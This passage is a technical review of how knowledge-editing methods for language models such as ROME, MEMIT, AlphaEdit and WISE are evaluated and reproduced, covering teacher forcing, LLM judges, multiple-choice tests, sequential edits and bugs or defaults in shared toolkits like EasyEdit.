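It is also impossible to say how much of the inflation came from teacher forcing alone. Removing it lowers the average score of the five methods in the table by 19 points, and letting the answer run on lowers it by 20. Without the instruction before the question, the same two changes lower the average by 4 and 61 points. In that case, letting the answer run on lowers FT-M's score from 1.000 to 0.202, probably because the question-and-answer format helps a model to stop.

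### A thousand edits in a row

An organisation that used knowledge editing would continually have new facts to add, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. On the stricter test, average reliability was 9.3%. They describe this as the average without FT-M, but the figures in their table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

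R-ROME answered 0.1% of the questions correctly on all three models. Gupta and colleagues reported a score of 97.92 after 5,000 edits, but they counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. A badly damaged model can meet that criterion while giving both answers a tiny probability. They also used different models and facts.

After 1,000 edits, GRACE left all answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but it got only about 2% of the edited questions right. A method can easily achieve perfect locality if its edits rarely take effect.

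The researchers tracked 100 MEMIT edits made in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated as new edits overwrote it, and later batches worked less well from the start.

FT-M's lead suggested that fine-tuning deserved another look. In existing editing code, fine-tuning trains on one fact until the model has memorised it, then moves on to the next without returning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) went back to the ordinary procedure, which passes through the whole list several times. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ZsRE, scored without teacher forcing, this change alone raised FT-M's reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% and AdaLoRA's from 3.8% to 90.5%. FT-L stayed at zero because it still trained on the last token only. Training on several facts at a time also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

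They then searched for the best layer to train and compared fine-tuning at that layer with six specialised methods. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to the same model, fine-tuning scored 98.97% and the next best method, RLEdit, scored 66.67%. After 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, fine-tuning scored 99.8% on reliability and 57.6% on reworded questions.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because sequential methods see each fact once, while this procedure needs all the earlier facts and trains on them again whenever new ones arrive. Yang and colleagues reply that facts rarely arrive one at a time and that retraining takes under a second per edit. That seems right for most practical purposes, and it makes the case for the specialised methods much weaker than their published scores suggested.

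### What EasyEdit and newer papers test now

EasyEdit added the stricter test and a script to run it in March 2025. The teacher-forced test is still available, and in 2026 the README still showed the original table of scores, with ROME at 92.45 and no note that the stricter test gives much lower numbers. Two papers that use EasyEdit can therefore report very different reliability scores for the same method, depending on which test they ran.

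Papers from 2026 differ in whether they use teacher forcing to test edits. *KLOD* (2026) follows EasyEdit's teacher-forced protocol. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate its own tokens, but still cuts the answer to the target's length and counts matching tokens. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* treats scores without teacher forcing as a core metric.

Locality also needs a better test. Many papers check whether the edited model still gives the dataset's answer to an unrelated question, but Llama-3's answer matched the dataset's on only about 33% of the ZsRE questions that Liu and colleagues sampled. Even when the answers matched, Llama-3 almost never used the dataset's exact words. EasyEdit avoids this problem by comparing the edited model's output with the original model's, but only token by token. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the full next-token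 probabilities before and after the edit, for example with the KL divergence that SteeringSafety uses as a filter. This also detects changes too small to alter the chosen token.

### What an LLM judge can miss

Replacing teacher forcing with an LLM judge solves one problem, but the judge still evaluates only the text of an answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited models would choose their new answers when also offered their original ones. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three recent methods, then asked multiple-choice questions that included both answers. They use "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer when asked directly but does not choose it from the list.

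The table gives the percentage of edited questions on which each test recorded the new answer.

| Method | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, own output | LLM judge | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

The three methods score similarly with teacher forcing, but on the multiple-choice test AlphaEdit scores far higher than the other two, which are not much better than no edit.

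A change in probabilities did not guarantee a change of choice either. Gu and colleagues measured the margin between the new answer y and the original answer o after the edit:

margin = log p(y | x) − log p(o | x)

RLEdit's average margin was 8.17, which corresponds to a new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. The model still chose the new answer from the list less than half the time.

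The judge's scores also have problems. The judge gave the unedited model a higher score than exact matching did, presumably because it accepts other wordings, but it gave RLEdit a much lower one (58.9 against 72.5), which may be due to extra text after a correct answer. Gu and colleagues point out that the targets usually have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512, and that its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Judging also took an estimated 651 minutes without parallel processing, compared with less than one minute for the multiple-choice test.

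Gu and colleagues treat the multiple-choice results as evidence of whether an edit has really changed the model's memory. That may go too far, because choosing from a list is another behaviour, and the steering experiments with relabelled answers showed that answer letters can easily affect it. The template Gu and colleagues published always lists the original answer as A and the new one as B. When they varied the wording, the order and the "uncertain" option on the unedited model, its average rate of choosing the new answer ranged from 38% to 51%. UltraEdit's lead over the unedited model, less than four points, is well within that 13-point spread, but AlphaEdit's lead of 46 points is not.

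Even after an AlphaEdit edit, the model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time when the prompt contained a short passage supporting the original answer. The unedited model chose it more often (14.0%) with the same passage. This is not always a fault, because users often want the model to follow a passage in the prompt. But a company that edits a fact and also lets its chatbot search old documents could easily get the old answer back.

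Reversing an edit was difficult too. Gu and colleagues changed the 1,000 facts to false answers and then back again. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answers 79.4% of the time after the first round of edits but only 56.8% after the last, although both rounds had the same target answers. The model edited with RLEdit ended at 27.8%, below the unedited model's 33.7%.

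## What shared code has made reproducible

In the narrowest sense, a result is reproducible if running the same code again gives the same number. Getting that number from independently written code is stronger evidence, and finding that the conclusion holds for other models and settings is stronger still. Toolkits have made reruns much easier, but a rerun also repeats any mistake in the code.

Even a rerun can fail, and *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, gives several reasons. Papers leave out details for lack of space, so some details appear only in the code. The code sometimes differs from what the paper describes. The published code may also lack some of the processing behind the reported results.

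### Running the same code again

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used knowledge editing to make a model forget facts about fictional authors. To check their setup, they first ran three methods through EasyEdit on ZsRE questions with Llama-2-7B and compared the results with EasyEdit's own results.

| Method | Run | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
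|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | EasyEdit's | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| ROME | Rerun | 96.17 | 91.02 | 98.36 | 57.86 |
| IKE | EasyEdit's | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| IKE | Rerun | 99.63 | 99.24 | 64.11 | 70.80 |
| WISE | EasyEdit's | 77 | 72 | 100 | – |
| WISE | Rerun | 81 | 76 | 100 | – |

Every score is within about five points of the original. Hossain and Kagal kept EasyEdit's settings for IKE and WISE but changed ROME's learning rate to 0.1, so the ROME run is not strictly a rerun. The new rate may explain why ROME's reliability rose by almost four points, but so may the bug fixes that EasyEdit's developers had made to ROME since publishing their scores. WISE also rose by four points, with no change of settings.

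WISE matched EasyEdit's scores but failed at the actual task. Hossain and Kagal used WISE to replace facts about the authors with evasive answers, and its reliability in EasyEdit was 87.85%. But when they asked the model what genre one author wrote in, it still gave the original answer, historical fiction. They explain that WISE stores edits in a side memory that the model does not use when it generates text.

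That explanation cannot hold for every use of WISE. Singh (2026) ran WISE on GPT-J through EasyEdit in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*. EasyEdit's metric counted 141 of 147 edits as successful, and 98 of the new answers appeared in the generated text. The side memory clearly affected generation there, so the two papers may have used different versions of the library or called it differently.

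Singh also reports that EasyEdit's `edit()` restores the original weights before it returns if `sequential_edit=False`, so a researcher who then queries the model is testing the unedited version. EasyEdit gives no error, so the researcher could easily conclude that the editing method had failed. Singh avoids this by setting the option to true, saving a copy of the original weights and restoring them after each test. This behavior probably does not explain Hossain and Kagal's result, because the probabilities in their WISE models changed with the editing target.

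### Getting the same result from different code

Wu and colleagues used pyvene to reproduce the main figure of the 2022 paper that introduced ROME. The figure comes from causal tracing, a method for finding where a model retrieves a fact. Two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so the reproduction makes it less likely that the original result came from a coding error.

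"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" gives GPT2-XL the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". It then adds random noise to the input vectors for the first four tokens, which make up the subject, so that the model can no longer recall the city reliably. Next, it restores one activation to its value from the run without noise and measures how probable the right answer becomes. If the probability rises a lot, that activation carries information about the fact.

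The experiment restores each of three kinds of activation at 48 layers and seven tokens, or 1,008 combinations in all. For the MLP and attention, it restores about ten neighbouring layers at a time. The main loop takes about 20 lines of pyvene code, plus a short function that builds the configuration.

Wu and colleagues report that their figure fully reproduces the original. It shows the same two important places, an early one at the subject and a late one near the end of the prompt. But they tested only one prompt and gave no numerical comparison, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

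Reproducing the figure also does not show which layer is best to edit. ROME's developers used causal tracing to choose the layer, but as Singh points out, researchers found in 2023 that editing often works equally well at layers that causal tracing does not highlight.

No published study appears to have run one steering method through two libraries and compared the outputs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same intervention in four libraries, but they compared speed. Jørgensen and Hansen reran AxBench baselines and got scores that largely agreed with the originals, which is reassuring about AxBench but is little evidence about other toolkits.

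Such a study would take no more than an afternoon. A researcher could give repeng and Dialz the same contrastive pairs, model and layer, and measure the angle between the two steering vectors. To test the hooks separately, they could apply one vector at the same strength in both libraries and compare the next-token probabilities. These tests would reveal differences in centring, layer numbering and token choice.

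### The AlphaEdit replication

AlphaEdit is a 2025 method designed to add new facts without disturbing old ones. Like ROME, it treats a weight matrix W as a table that turns keys into values. Its developers collect the keys of knowledge they want to preserve in a matrix K₀. They then compute a projection P that turns all these keys into zero, and apply it to every update Δ:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

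The preserved keys therefore keep their old values, however large the update is. In the earlier ROME example, changing the value of (1, 1) to (3, 1) also changed the value of (1, 0). If (1, 0) is a preserved key, P keeps only the second number of any key. The new matrix then has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), which changes the value of (1, 1) to (3, 1) and leaves the value of (1, 0) unchanged. However, the value of (0, 1) changes to (2, 1), because (0, 1) is not in K₀ and so is not protected.

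Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code and changed it only to fix dependency problems. As in the original experiment, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows their results for Llama3-8B on CounterFact.

| Score | Unedited model, replication | AlphaEdit, published | AlphaEdit, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 7.80 | 98.90 | 99.25 |
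| Generalization | 10.58 | 94.22 | 93.40 |
| Specificity | 89.48 | 67.88 | 68.96 |
| Fluency | 568.69 | 622.49 | 569.48 |
| Consistency | 3.55 | 32.40 | 3.44 |

The first three scores are calculated from probabilities. Efficacy, for example, is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. All three match the published results to within about one point. Fluency and consistency are measured on text the model writes. Consistency measures how well this text fits the new fact, and the replication's score is about a tenth of the published one. The replication's consistency scores were also lower for GPT2-XL (2.57 against a published 39.38) and GPT-J (15.44 against 42.08).

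Editing cannot explain all of this, because the unedited Llama3-8B scored only 3.55. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a function called `generate_fast()`, which generates answers to several prompts at once. It first processes as many tokens of each prompt as the shortest one has, so five each for prompts of five and eight tokens. They think the cache of results for earlier tokens may then become misaligned for the longer prompt. If so, the model would continue from a garbled version of that prompt.

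Suresh and Hariharan replaced the function with the standard one from Hugging Face and processed each prompt separately. The unedited model's consistency rose towards the published level, but the edited model's stayed low and its text was still incoherent. They could not tell whether the code had another fault or whether AlphaEdit had damaged the model's writing in a way that the probability scores did not reflect.

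Results from another group make damage from editing less likely. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a consistency of 32.12 for AlphaEdit on LLaMA3, up from 24.35 without editing. They made 1,000 edits, while the replication made 2,000, so the comparison is not exact. But in the replication itself, Llama3-8B scored 0.61 on MMLU before editing and 0.62 after 2,000 edits. This suggests that the model still worked, but it does not rule out damage to longer texts, because a model can answer an exam question in very few words.

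The suspected function also does not fully explain the result. It is in the released code, and if the original team used it too, they still got 32.40. Either their software was different or the public code lacks something they used, which *Position* warns can happen.

### Old code and newer software

Different software versions are a plausible cause of differing results. Developers often list the exact versions their code needs so that others can recreate the environment. According to the copy of AlphaEdit's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the code needs PyTorch 1.12.1 and Transformers 4.23.1.

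That version of Transformers dates from October 2022, before Meta released its first Llama model, so repeating the Llama3-8B experiment requires a newer version. Newer versions store the cache differently, which could affect a function that manages the cache directly. Suresh and Hariharan do not test this, but running the same edited model with several versions of Transformers would be a simple way to check.

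AlphaEdit's developers also provide a precomputed matrix for Llama3-8B-instruct. It summarises the keys of ordinary text, as C does in ROME's formula. Computing the equivalent matrix for MEMIT on GPT2-XL took Singh three hours. As long as the download link works, sharing the file saves others this computation and lets everyone use the same matrix.

A toolkit with active developers is less likely to stop working, but its results can change. Because of EasyEdit's fixes to ROME and the new default loader in TransformerLens 3.0, a script that uses either toolkit can give different results in different years. Researchers who name the toolkit but not its version leave readers to guess which code they ran.

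### New models and longer runs

Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit on models that its developers had not tried. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, though the two datasets define success differently.

| Model | CounterFact, unedited | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | ZsRE, unedited | ZsRE, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 | 91.70 | 29.85 | 88.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 32.66 | 92.88 |
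| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 | 99.80 | 40.93 | 96.81 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 | 48.85 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 | 45.25 | 10.85 | 0.43 |

AlphaEdit worked well on the Llama and Qwen models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2's first scores were close to zero, partly because the scoring code mishandled its tokenizer, which puts a start token before every text, including the target answer. The code looked up the probability of the start token instead of the answer, and in the wrong position. After Suresh and Hariharan fixed this, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.0001.

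The table shows Gemma's results after the fix, so a problem with the editing remained. Suresh and Hariharan hypothesise that an extra normalisation step interferes. AlphaEdit assumes that an MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream, but Gemma-2 first scales it to a standard size. If an edit doubled the MLP's output, for example, the scaling would cancel the change.

On Phi-3, editing had almost no effect on the CounterFact score. Phi-3 combines several weight matrices that Llama keeps separate, and Suresh and Hariharan think this may cause AlphaEdit to edit the wrong part of the model. They also suggest that Phi-3's training as a chat model makes it less likely to complete bare sentences.

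The scoring could also be at fault here. The unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, although it wrote factually correct text when generating freely. The edits did change Phi-3, lowering its accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions from 3.23% to 0.01%.

Suresh and Hariharan had to choose AlphaEdit's settings for the new models themselves, and they edited layers roughly 15% to 30% of the way through each model. A bad choice of layers could also have caused the failures. The results show that the released method does not transfer automatically, but it might still work on Phi-3 or Gemma-2 with different settings.

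Suresh and Hariharan also increased the number of edits to 10,000, whereas the original paper stopped at 3,000. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models tested. After 10,000, it had returned to 97.83% on GPT-J and 69.35% on Llama3-8B. They suggest that the space for new edits fills up, but say that GPT-J's recovery could be an evaluation error.

An error in the efficacy results seems quite likely. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's efficacy rose while its MMLU score fell from 0.52 to 0.11 and its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, fell from 0.84 to 0.33. The loss of general ability is more convincing than the efficacy results because it appears on several tests, measured every 1,000 edits.

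Long runs with ROME are also hard to reproduce. Singh found that within 25 ROME edits, GPT-J lost all the earlier edits and changed its answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured 89.03% efficacy on ZsRE after 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-J, but only 1.47% on LLaMA3. The two studies used different data and scoring, and the fault in ROME's original code may also contribute to the difference in results if only one group used the corrected version.

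### Shared mistakes and inherited defaults

The main argument for common code is that it removes accidental differences. If two methods use the same model loader, dataset and scoring, a gap between their results is more likely to come from the methods. More users also have a chance to find a bug, and developers can fix it once for everyone. For example, two groups independently found the fault in ROME's code.

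Private code gets less of this scrutiny. Singh found a bug in the code for INLAY, a new editing method, only by auditing the code after the main results were ready. The code that generated answers skipped two checks that the scoring code could apply. Fixing the bug changed one main score from just 0.2253 to 0.2283, but people outside the project probably wouldn't have noticed a larger error.

A drawback of shared code is that a single bad default can affect many papers. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such a default in how ROME and MEMIT compute an edit. Both methods search for a new activation for the subject that makes the model give the new answer. The usual learning rate for this search is 0.5, which lets the activation change a lot at each step. The activation often becomes far longer than normal, and the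 code then shortens it to a set limit that is still outside the normal range.

PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit all inherited this setting. Researchers had little reason to question it, because it makes editing fast and the model still gives the new answer. The side effects appear in other questions about the same subject. Suppose an edit changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. Asked what year Microsoft was founded, the model may then assign "Steve Jobs" a higher probability than the correct year. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT caused this kind of error for 73% of such questions.

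MEMIT-LTI, a later method, adds three groups of constraints to reduce these errors. Ye and colleagues compared it with ordinary MEMIT at a learning rate of 0.01, and ordinary MEMIT did better on every measure. They also raised the limit on search steps from 25 to 100, because a slower search needs more steps to finish, so the result reflects both the learning rate and the higher limit.

MEMIT and MEMIT-LTI both use this default learning rate, so its effect is hard to detect by comparing them. Part of the problem that MEMIT-LTI solves may come from the learning rate, even though the comparison looks fair. EasyEdit made the test easier because Ye and colleagues built their experiments on its code and had to change only a few settings.

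Nobody seems to have counted how many papers from 2026 take their settings from a toolkit, but examples are easy to find. Ye and colleagues use EasyEdit's settings for their other baselines. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to edit models' moral judgements, uses EasyEdit with its default settings. Its fine-tuning baselines include FT-L, the toolkit's default, which did much worse than FT-M in EasyEdit's tests. The baseline scores in *HiEdit* (2026) come from the code for AlphaEdit and RLEdit, so a fault in either program could affect several scores at once.

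A default that weakens every method equally may not change their ranking. It does more harm when it affects only one side of a comparison, as FT-L does when a paper reports that specialised editing beats fine-tuning. Researchers can reduce this risk by tuning the baseline as carefully as their own method.

They can also run an important comparison through a second implementation, since results can differ widely between implementations. For example, AlphaEdit's success rate with GPT-J on CounterFact was 99.80% when Suresh and Hariharan ran the official code, but 46.82% when Singh ran it through EasyEdit, even though Singh restored the model after each edit, which should have made success easier.

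Much of this gap probably comes from scoring. The official code checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Singh instead tested a smaller set of 147 facts by checking whether the new answer appeared in generated text, and AlphaEdit succeeded 89.12% of the time. Saving the edited models from both programs and scoring each with both sets of tests would show how much of the gap comes from the editing code.
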